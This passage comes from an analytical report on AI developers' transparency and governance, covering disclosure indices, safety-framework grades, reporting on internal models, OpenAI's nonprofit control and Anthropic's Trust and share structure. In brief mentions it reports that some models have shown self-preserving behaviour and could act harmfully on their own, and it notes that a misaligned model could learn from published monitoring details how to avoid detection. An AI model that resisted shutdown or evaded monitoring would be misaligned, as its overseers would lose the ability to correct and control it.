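The researchers also changed most of the 100 indicators, keeping only nine as they were, adding 55 new ones, and altering, splitting or merging the rest. Many became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for listing vague abilities such as "text generation", but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Some became easier, so a company need only name its five largest sources of each type of data, and it can earn a point for saying it lacks a figure if it names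 the supplier that has it.

The best evidence of a real decline therefore comes from companies that stopped answering questions they used to answer. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. Mistral's case is less clear, because the researchers scored a downloadable model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025. Some companies have become more secretive, Meta most obviously, but the 17-point fall exaggerates how much less the industry as a whole discloses.

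No 2026 edition seems to have appeared yet. The 2025 scores are for models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which came out before California's SB 53 took effect and before the European Union could impose fines under its AI Act. The scores are a baseline for judging those laws and cannot yet show whether the laws work.

A narrower survey, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), examines what 13 developers publish about the effects of their models after release and finds uneven progress. It also warns that companies increasingly share information in private, and that recent laws and voluntary commitments encourage this. The researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). The need to search so widely suggests that an ordinary reader would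 struggle to find the same information.

### What stays hidden

Companies disclose least about training data. On average they met 15% of the indicators on its basic properties, such as its size and the languages it contains, and eight of the 13 met none. Only IBM named the sources from which it licenses data, although journalists have reported many such deals. One likely reason is the risk of lawsuits, since a detailed list of sources would help plaintiffs. Authors and publishers are suing several developers over copyright, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues expect scores to rise in later editions because the European Union requires companies to publish a summary of their training content.

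Companies are almost as secretive about computing power. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much they used to train their models, how much energy and water the training took, and what the whole project cost. This lack of disclosure matters for the climate and for regulation. Anyone checking whether a model crosses a legal computing threshold usually has to rely on an outside estimate.

Companies are much more willing to publish what a model can do than what could go wrong with it. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before releasing the model and published the results when they released it. Good capability results attract customers, while a documented risk might be used against the company in court. Many companies describe their safeguards, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence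 of how well those safeguards work.

Even the published test results are hard to interpret. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests (train-test overlap). A model trained on the test questions may just reproduce memorized answers. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests.

Outsiders learn little about how people use the models after release. No company gave detailed figures on how much its models are used. Anthropic disclosed more than most about what people use its models for, publishing an analysis of a million conversations. Companies also disclose little about accidents and misuse. The 2025 index was the first to cover disclosure of major security incidents and cases of misuse, as part of a group of seven indicators on monitoring after release. Companies met 43% of these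 seven indicators on average, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none.

Several companies gave reasons for withholding information. Anthropic used one standard sentence about protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google was more specific, saying that naming data sources could help someone plant harmful material in them, and that no standard method exists for reporting environmental effects. Google also argued that a figure for computing power might be harmless by itself, but that a rival could combine it with a model's size, its design and a summary of its data to work out how Google had built the model.

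This last argument has some merit, because a reader can learn more from several facts together than from each one alone. It is a reason to choose carefully which facts to publish, but not to withhold all of them. A figure for water use, for example, would help a rival very little.

Disclosures about how companies protect model weights from theft suggest that they sometimes overestimate the danger of sharing information. Companies had long been reluctant to describe these protections. An earlier study that Wan and colleagues cite found that 11 of the 16 companies that had made voluntary safety commitments to the US government had published nothing about them by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies described their protections, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not disclosing other information. The researchers believe that companies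 can give this level of detail with little or no loss of security.

### Grading the promises

The index measures what companies have disclosed, but companies also promise disclosures in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published after pledging to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six other companies, including Mistral, had made the same pledge but still not published a framework.

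The graders work or worked at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. They marked each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. A firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something.

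Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 16%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, but the standard is deliberately high, since nuclear power has had decades to develop its rules. A comparison within the industry is more informative. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most frameworks fall well short of commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

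The marks for transparency are higher but very uneven. The table shows them for three frontier developers.

| Commitment | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the results of model evaluations | 77% | 64% | 43% |
| Tell the public about risks | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Explain who makes safety decisions | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Share information with governments and other companies | 90% | 10% | 50% |
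| Overall score for the framework | 34% | 33% | 20% |

Anthropic had promised to tell the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its existing standard. OpenAI mentioned working with governments but did not specify what it would tell them. Google DeepMind referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming any. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, so all twelve scored zero on that criterion. Under its own framework, a company could therefore invite evaluators in and still stop the public from reading what they found.

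The study also provides evidence on the objection that companies will make vaguer promises if the law enforces them. These frameworks were already vague before SB 53 took effect, so the law cannot be the original cause. Some had also become weaker by then. In February 2025 xAI published a draft with specific limits on dangerous capabilities and a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The final version, published in August, contained neither. In July xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's limits.

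xAI gave no clear reason for these changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company had learned that its limits were badly chosen or just found them inconvenient. SB 53 requires companies to explain material changes, which should make this easier to judge. Anthropic did explain its changes when it replaced its framework in February 2026 and removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's 34% is for the older framework.

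SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company it graded, write the framework that came third, so it was not wholly independent. It discloses this and publishes its reasoning for all 780 marks, so readers can check whether it was generous.

### A good score for a bad practice

A company can earn a high transparency score by fully describing poor practices, and it gets no credit for good practices it doesn't disclose. For example, one indicator in the index covers the pay, location and legal protection of the people who produce training data, and a company would earn that point even if it disclosed that it paid them very little. The index also weights every indicator equally, so publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies did, counts as much as publishing the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The separate scores for risks and safeguards are more useful to someone who cares mainly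 about catastrophic risk, and Anthropic and OpenAI do much better on those than their totals suggest.

The grades for safety frameworks have a similar weakness. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a company had committed to a process, not whether the process was any good. A company could earn marks for setting a clear limit on dangerous capabilities even if the limit was too high to stop anything. A company might also break its commitment. xAI received 75%, one of the highest marks, for its commitment to tell the public about risks, yet it released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share its evaluation results. Conversely, a company may take precautions that it never writes down.

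Different measures can rank the same companies differently. Meta's framework scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's because it made firmer commitments and described in more detail how a model might cause a disaster. But Google scored ten points higher than Meta in the Transparency Index, which measures what companies actually disclose. A customer or legislator who relied on only one ranking could easily draw the wrong conclusion about either company.

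Published information can still be hard to find or use. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to search for disclosures by the six companies that had not written reports. The agent found relevant material that human experts had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, though the experts still had to discard its mistakes. Smith and colleagues cite an audit of more than 32,000 model cards that found their information uneven and often lacking.

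### What happens before release

Outsiders learn the least about models that companies use internally. The Transparency Index scores each company's main released model, so it reveals almost nothing about a stronger one that the company's engineers may already be using. State laws mostly let companies decide what to include in the confidential summaries on internal use.

Charnock and colleagues wrote the most detailed proposal for what such reports should contain. They divide the information into four categories and consider what a company might lose by disclosing each.

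| Category | What companies should disclose | What could go wrong | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones; where they are more capable; scores on tests of AI research and programming; their share of the computing used to run models internally | Rivals learn about strategy or a coming model, and may speed up their own work | Tell regulators first and the public after a short delay; publish summary figures |
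| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews | Rivals copy working methods; the public or regulators object to how little people supervise | Publish a general description and give the details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety measures | Which safeguards apply; how the company has tried to defeat them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to avoid detection | Publish how the company trains models to behave; keep details of monitoring in private reports |
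| Governance | Which uses the company forbids; who has access; how it responds to worrying behaviour; how it reviews its rules | Weak rules embarrass the company; rivals cite them to excuse their own | Publish a summary and allow confidential reviews |

Delayed disclosure works best for information that loses its commercial value quickly. For example, the fact that a new internal model belongs to the same family as a released one may be sensitive for a few months but harmless after the launch. Only regulators would need to know immediately, because they might have to act before the launch.

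Summary figures protect some secrets better than others. If a company tripled the share of its internal computing that goes to an unreleased model, it could publish an index that rises from 100 to 300 without revealing how many chips it has. Rivals would still see that something important had happened, and they might rush to catch up. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend private reports when publication could intensify a race. The public would then miss one of the clearest early signs that a company was beginning to automate its own research.

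Safety measures include training methods that shape a model's behaviour and safeguards that catch violations. A company can usually explain its training methods without helping anyone cause harm. Publishing the exact design of a monitoring system is more dangerous, but OpenAI has described in general terms how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment. Anthropic has disclosed that it tested Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use. These examples suggest that companies can usefully describe their internal safeguards without showing people how to evade them.

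Even with these remedies, a regulator may object to what it reads in private. Charnock and colleagues accept this and argue that finding a weakness early is in the company's interest. That is true if the company intends to fix the weakness, but a company that hopes to release a product first has a reason to describe the problem as vaguely as the rules allow.

If companies will not disclose everything, the researchers would start with four items that they consider useful and not too costly:

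- the worrying behaviour that the company watches for, and what it plans to do if it sees any;
- the important areas in which internal models differ from public ones;
- the safeguards on internal models;
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how.

Only the last of these questions has a numerical answer, so it is the easiest to compare over time. The question about how experts review changes is essential, because a company could report that people review every change even if they approve hundreds an hour without reading them. The list leaves out the share of computing that goes to internal models, presumably because it is more sensitive, so regulators who want to track the speed of automation would have to ask for it separately.

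Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. They prefer this to adding a section to each model card, since a company might use a model for months without releasing anything. This is difficult because internal systems change constantly, and the company would have to judge for itself which changes were significant. They discuss requiring an update whenever a change undermines the company's published safety case, its structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A company could then file a short report confirming the old argument if its models had barely changed, but would need to file a full one after a large jump in capability.

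They do not estimate how much staff time this would take, but they expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and what each one does. If a company cannot easily produce that list, that is a more serious problem than the work of reporting. They also think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a false statement would stay on record and could be used against the company later. This deterrent works only if someone eventually sees enough of the internal evidence to notice the contradiction. So far, such access has mostly depended on the companies' consent, as when four of them let METR assess their most capable internal models in 2026.

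## Do benefit corporations, trusts and nonprofit control give outsiders real power?

Disclosure laws let outsiders read about a company's decisions but give them no say in those decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further by giving power over their boards to bodies with a duty to a public purpose, which are a nonprofit foundation at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic. Both companies are also public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose.

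Whether benefit corporations, trusts and nonprofit control amount to open governance depends on who appoints and removes the directors, who can change the rules, who can sue if the company neglects its purpose, and who can read the governing documents.

| | Ordinary Delaware benefit corporation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes directors | Stockholders | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The Trust for four of seven; normally the founders for the other three |
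| Who can change the rules | The board and a majority of the stock | The board and stockholders, with advance notice of significant changes to state attorneys general | The board and, on most matters, the founders; the Trust's rights have their own conditions |
| Who can sue over the public purpose | Stockholders with 2% of the shares, or $2 million of shares if the company is listed | The same, and attorneys general can act against the nonprofit | Stockholders with $2 million of shares |
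| Which governing documents are public | The charter | The charter and the terms agreed with the attorneys general | The charter, the bylaws and a long prospectus |

### The duty to balance

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of a benefit corporation to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law does not fix how much weight directors must give each one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

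Suppose a benefit corporation's directors delay a profitable model for six months over safety concerns, and a stockholder sues. The directors have met their duty if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve, which is an easy standard to meet. They can openly put the public first. Directors of ordinary companies also have wide discretion, but they are ultimately supposed to use it for the stockholders, especially when they sell the company.

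If the directors release the model early, against the advice of their own safety staff, the same lenient test protects them. The people the model endangers cannot sue under the benefit corporation law, because it expressly gives directors no duty to them. Only stockholders can enforce the duty to balance, and they may well profit from the early release. The law therefore protects directors who want to put the public purpose first but does little to compel others to do so.

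Stockholders in a private company must also own at least 2% of its shares between them to sue. Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, so they would have needed about $19 billion of stock. Once a company's shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold falls to $2 million of stock if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, this is about 24,100 shares. A pension fund or a wealthy critic could afford that, but would still face the lenient test in court.

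The law also requires a benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years. The report must state the company's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, and the facts on how well it has done. The board chooses the standards. The company need not publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this.

A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Since 2020, a Delaware board has needed the votes of only a majority of the stock to do so, down from two-thirds. Elon Musk's xAI, which started in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, had dropped the status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change became widely known only in August 2025.

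### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with no stockholders. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped what investors could earn. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. On paper, a board with no duty to investors had complete power over the company.

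The board used that power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board and heard the news shortly before the public. It then offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow him. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave. Many of them had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

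The directors had the legal right to remove Altman, and no court overturned the dismissal. But they could not run the company without its staff, and they had not persuaded the staff, the investors or the public that they were right. They may also have known too little. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A body that can dismiss a chief executive still depends on him for most of its information unless it has its own sources.

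The public learned even less. OpenAI hired a law firm to review the episode and in March 2024 published only a summary. The reviewers had found a breakdown of trust and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. More came out only through Musk's lawsuit, in which Ilya Sutskever, another of the four directors, testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors.

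OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to turn its for-profit arm into a benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. These officials had real leverage because a state attorney general can sue to make a charity use its assets for its charitable purpose. Musk, a donor to the nonprofit, also tried to enforce that purpose in court. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while his case continued, and OpenAI completed it that October.

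This recapitalisation removed the caps on profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new benefit corporation, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the plan on several conditions:

- on questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not the stockholders' financial interests;
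- a safety committee of the Foundation can order precautions and can halt the release of a model;
- the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings as an observer;
- the company must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The first condition is much stronger than the ordinary duty to balance, because it forbids directors from trading safety against profit at all. The others also give outsiders something to enforce. But they are weakened because nearly the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began. A Foundation director who thinks the company is moving too fast may have approved its plans a week earlier as a company director. The Foundation agreed to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board, which helps but leaves them in the minority.

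OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. Altman has said the company will not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*), and its president, Greg Brockman, expects it to be ready in 2027 (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). One reason OpenAI gave for waiting was growing doubt about the safety of AI models (Deutschlandfunk, 2026, *Anthropic überflügelt bei Börsengang SpaceX-Erlös*).

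### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic concluded early on that benefit corporation status was too weak for the problems it foresaw. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the status gives the company's directors legal latitude to weigh the public's interests. But under that status alone, directors still answer to the stockholders who elect them.

In 2023 Anthropic created a trust of five people with no financial stake in the company and gave it a special class of stock. The Trust could choose one director at first and a majority later, as time passed and the company raised more money. The trustees choose their own successors, and Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain major actions. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) present this arrangement as a way to adjust corporate governance so that AI develops safely. They disclose that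 they advised Anthropic on the design.

The 2023 design also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted a way to repair it. But it published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the supermajority, so outsiders could not tell whether a few big investors could abolish the Trust. Directors appointed by the Trust became a majority of the board only in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

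Anthropic disclosed much more in the S-1 it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, on 26 October 2026. The company has five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share; together 49.9% on most matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters, through a single share | No |
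| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that the company was asking its shareholders to approve a new class of shares for the founders. The founders keep their 50.1% however many new shares Anthropic issues. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, they would keep it even if they gave away 98% of their shares, and each has pledged to give away 80%.

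Founder control can end, but only if at least five of the seven founders leave Founder LLC. Once fewer than three have remained for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F and Class E shares without payment (IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). The Trust's share does not expire, so the Trust would still choose most directors, and the Class A holders would elect the rest. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

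Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the offering closed the next day with 1.127 billion Class A shares sold (Anthropic, 2026). Before the listing, the company amended the filing several times, raising the price and the number of shares. Reports on the revised versions, including Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, describe the same division of votes.

### If the Trust's directors and the founders disagree

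Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the other founders want to release it in March, but the four directors the Trust elected want three more months of testing.

The board votes first. The Trust elects four of its seven members, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) confirms. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, hold two of the other seats. If the Trust's four directors oppose the release, it fails by four votes to three even if the other three back it. If management went ahead anyway, those four directors could replace the chief executive. The Trust could not dismiss him itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, because it has power only through the directors it chooses.

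The founders could then turn to the stockholders. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can direct the Class F share (Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*). With 50.1% of the votes, they can replace the three directors the Trust does not choose and pass or defeat most resolutions, whatever public investors want. But they cannot use these votes to remove the Trust's four directors, so the board would still be divided four to three.

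Public investors matter only if the founders cannot agree. If there is no majority inside Founder LLC, its votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes favoured a resolution, 60% of the founders' special votes would too, and the resolution would pass. Even then the founders would have a good deal of influence, because they vote their own Class A shares as they like. At the end of September they together held about 1.7 billion of these shares, including some stock options, which is more than the company sold to the public.

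The founders might instead try to win over the trustees, who could replace the four directors with people willing to release the model. One of the five trustee seats was empty when Anthropic filed, so the other four trustees might have split evenly, which would have left the directors and the delay in place.

The founders' last option is to amend the charter. Under Delaware law, the board must normally approve an amendment before stockholders vote on it, so the Trust's directors could block an ordinary one. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the founders can overrule the Trust if they have the support of the employees, whose Class E shares carry votes on only a few matters. The founders' 50.1% is not enough on its own.

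The Trust's directors would win the dispute over the model, and the founders could win a dispute over the Trust itself if the staff supported them. In 2023 OpenAI's employees reversed a board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote. They too have money at stake, since those who are not founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. When the founders' share ends, the employees' class ends with it. This would presumably remove this way of overruling the Trust, so the Trust might be strongest after the people who designed it have gone.

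### Arguments for and against this kind of control

Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and that a company with a dangerous product needs protection from investors who want quick returns. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts the seven founders with Musk, who alone holds most of the power at SpaceX. No single founder can direct the Class F share, and the trustees gain nothing if the share price rises. On listing day, Amodei promised to take as long as needed to be confident that the company's systems were safe, and not to "bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

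Similar arrangements have not necessarily lost investors money. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The share structure may not have caused the difference, since successful founders may find it easier to demand special shares. The figures also don't measure safety.

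One objection is that the founders, who hold half the votes through Class F, are not outsiders. Two of them run the company. Only the Trust gives power to people outside management, and it chooses its own members. Members of the public cannot nominate, vote for or remove trustees, and buying ordinary shares gives them a claim on profits but almost no say in the company. The limited voting power of ordinary shares is also a difficulty for the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to spread ownership of AI companies widely.

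Another objection is that investors sometimes ask for more caution. The Straits Times notes that activist shareholders at Meta, where the founder also controls the vote, tried for years to raise children's safety policy at annual meetings. The company resisted them and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Special voting shares protect a company from cautious investors as well as greedy ones. If Anthropic's founders became reckless, its more careful investors could not outvote them.

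Critics also question what the Trust is for. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. They are independent and experienced, and may well be good at choosing directors. But none had made a career in AI safety research, unlike Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees. They and the directors they choose must rely on staff or outside experts to judge whether a model is safe enough.

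Finally, a company's financial commitments can limit what its board can do, whoever controls it. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within a year. Some of the cloud contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the computers. At the end of September, before it received the money from the offering, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could afford a pause on new models for some months. A longer pause would be harder because the payments would continue without the income from new models.

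### What the stock-market filing revealed

Before 2026, Anthropic had published hundreds of pages about its models but far less about its finances and control rights. It had to describe both to sell shares to the public. The disclosures showed how the founders' votes work, how many shares each founder holds, and which people the company leaves out. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member of Founder LLC and has no part in its 50.1%.

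They could also see what the company depends on. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss of $567 million. About 48% of revenue in the first half of the year came through cloud marketplaces owned by partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell competing models. These figures help an outsider judge how much commercial pressure the directors face when they consider a delay, and no safety framework or model card has to include them.

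The filing also shows that giving a trust control of the board can exempt a company from other governance rules. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the Trust elects most of its board. Anthropic is using the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, where the rules would otherwise require independent members. But two directors elected by the Trust, Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's committee on safety and risk.

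The filing's risk section runs to about 94 pages, but it is less informative about the dangers of AI. Anthropic warns investors that its models may take harmful actions on their own, that some have shown self-preserving behaviour, and that a catastrophic incident could cause more damage than it can insure against. These are striking admissions for a company selling shares, but companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, which gives them little reason to state how likely each one is. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

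He finds the business plan more revealing. On his reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and the company believes it will lose to its rivals if this fails. It will accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to its models and staff, but will slow its progress only if the rest of the industry does too. This commitment is narrower than Amodei's promise on listing day sounded. The two can be consistent, since a company may delay an unsafe model without slowing its research overall, but an investor who heard only the speech might expect more restraint than the filing commits the company to.

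Statements in the filing also have more legal force than those in a blog post. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood or omission, people who bought shares in the offering can sue the company for their losses without proving that it meant to mislead them. Anthropic's offering raised more than $90 billion, so buyers' claims could be thousands of times larger than the maximum fine under California's SB 53. But buyers can recover only their investment losses, so they would get nothing for a false safety claim that harmed the public without lowering the share price.

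Anthropic must now publish audited accounts every year and report certain events within four business days, including a director's departure. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations or policies, and an executive knows this, the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote about it. If OpenAI had been a listed company in November 2023, this rule would not have made its board explain why it dismissed Altman, though it might have made public an account from a director who resigned in protest.

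Securities law bases disclosure on what matters to a reasonable investor, so it leaves out much that matters to everyone else. Anthropic does not have to file the full results of its safety tests, describe each model its staff use internally, or report a near miss that had no material effect on the business. The trustees may advise the company as well as choose directors, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that they have no authority over strategy or daily management. If they privately urged the board to delay a model and the board refused, these rules generally would not require Anthropic to tell the public unless a director resigned over it.

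## Would wider ownership or public seats on the board work better?

Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's Foundation give power to a few people whom the public did not choose. Some proposals would spread that power more widely by selling shares in AI companies to people all over the world, or by giving workers, citizens or outside experts a formal role in the companies' decisions.

### Open global investment

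Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, makes the case for selling shares widely. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and he has in mind AI capable enough to transform the economy, the labour market and national security. His model has five features:

- people and institutions around the world can invest in the company that develops AGI;
- legal and political safeguards make it hard for any government to seize the company;
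- the board oversees management more closely than usual, for example by meeting more often and having its own resources;
- a government sets the rules for responsible development, and may become a partner in the company;
- countries add international agreements as far as these are desirable and feasible.

The model can have one such company or several, and Bostrom does not say which would be better. His main example is a single American company with three classes of shares. Anyone may buy ordinary shares, which carry one vote each. Shares with ten votes might go only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, and shares with 1,000 votes to founders and other key parties. Rival powers could invest too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.

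He gives these numbers only as an illustration and would ideally like both profits and votes to be widely spread. But with these numbers, votes can be far more concentrated than profits. If 90 of every 100 shares carry one vote each, nine carry ten votes each and one carries 1,000, whoever owns that last share has 85% of the 1,180 votes.

The host government could still ban an unsafe product or stop development until the company met certain standards. It would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make these promises believable, the company could put data centres in several countries. Governments could also each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while enough governments kept sending signed messages. Two-thirds of the countries could then shut down the computers if the United States seized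 the company. This would give foreigners a real veto, though it is meant to protect their investment rather than to stop a dangerous model.

### A national project or an international one

Bostrom compares models of governance by how much of the world they include, whether powerful people have reason to accept and keep to them, and whether anyone could set them up in time. He thinks open investment does better overall than a national project like the Manhattan Project. A project owned by the United States would exclude about 96% of the world's people. It might not be very democratic for Americans either. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president.

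He supports the point about inclusion with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has an equal share, towards 1, when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, shared a national project equally and nobody else had any of it, the coefficient would be 1 minus 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is between 0.90 and 0.92, so by this measure open investment is less unequal.

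Another common measure, the share held by the top 1%, leads to the opposite conclusion. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so if they shared the project equally, the 1% of the world's people with the largest stakes would hold about 24% of it. The richest 1% already own almost half of the world's wealth, and financial assets are more concentrated than wealth in general. A national project would therefore leave out more people, but open investment would give more to the very rich. His figure for share ownership also measures money, and special voting shares could make influence much more unequal.

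Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks what realistic alternative would give them more. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf, and taxes on the company's profits would spread some of the gains.

An international project might include more of the world. One model is CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states run jointly. Another is Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a satellite network and gave its members votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. Other countries might see such a project as more legitimate than an American company, and might avoid paying American tax on their share of the profits. But Bostrom expects the treaties to take a long time and the project to need a lot of public money. Staff from almost 200 countries would also make it hard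 to keep secrets. The project would not automatically end competition either, since the Soviet Union and its allies built a rival to Intelsat.

He argues that open investment would be quicker to set up because it relies on property and company law that investors and courts already understand. Alphabet and Meta were already public companies when he wrote in 2025, and Anthropic has since gone public too. But company law also lets founders sell shares without giving up control, as they did at all three companies.

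Wider ownership might not bring more transparency either. Bostrom lists disclosure, closer scrutiny and whistleblower rules among the reasons AI companies might prefer to stay private. As possible remedies, he mentions exemptions from American securities rules and a listing in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda to minimise disclosure. A company that did this could have millions of new owners and disclose less to them than Anthropic had to disclose in its prospectus.

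### Three objections to the model

Critics have argued that open global investment will not work, that it will not do enough, and that it will have bad side effects.

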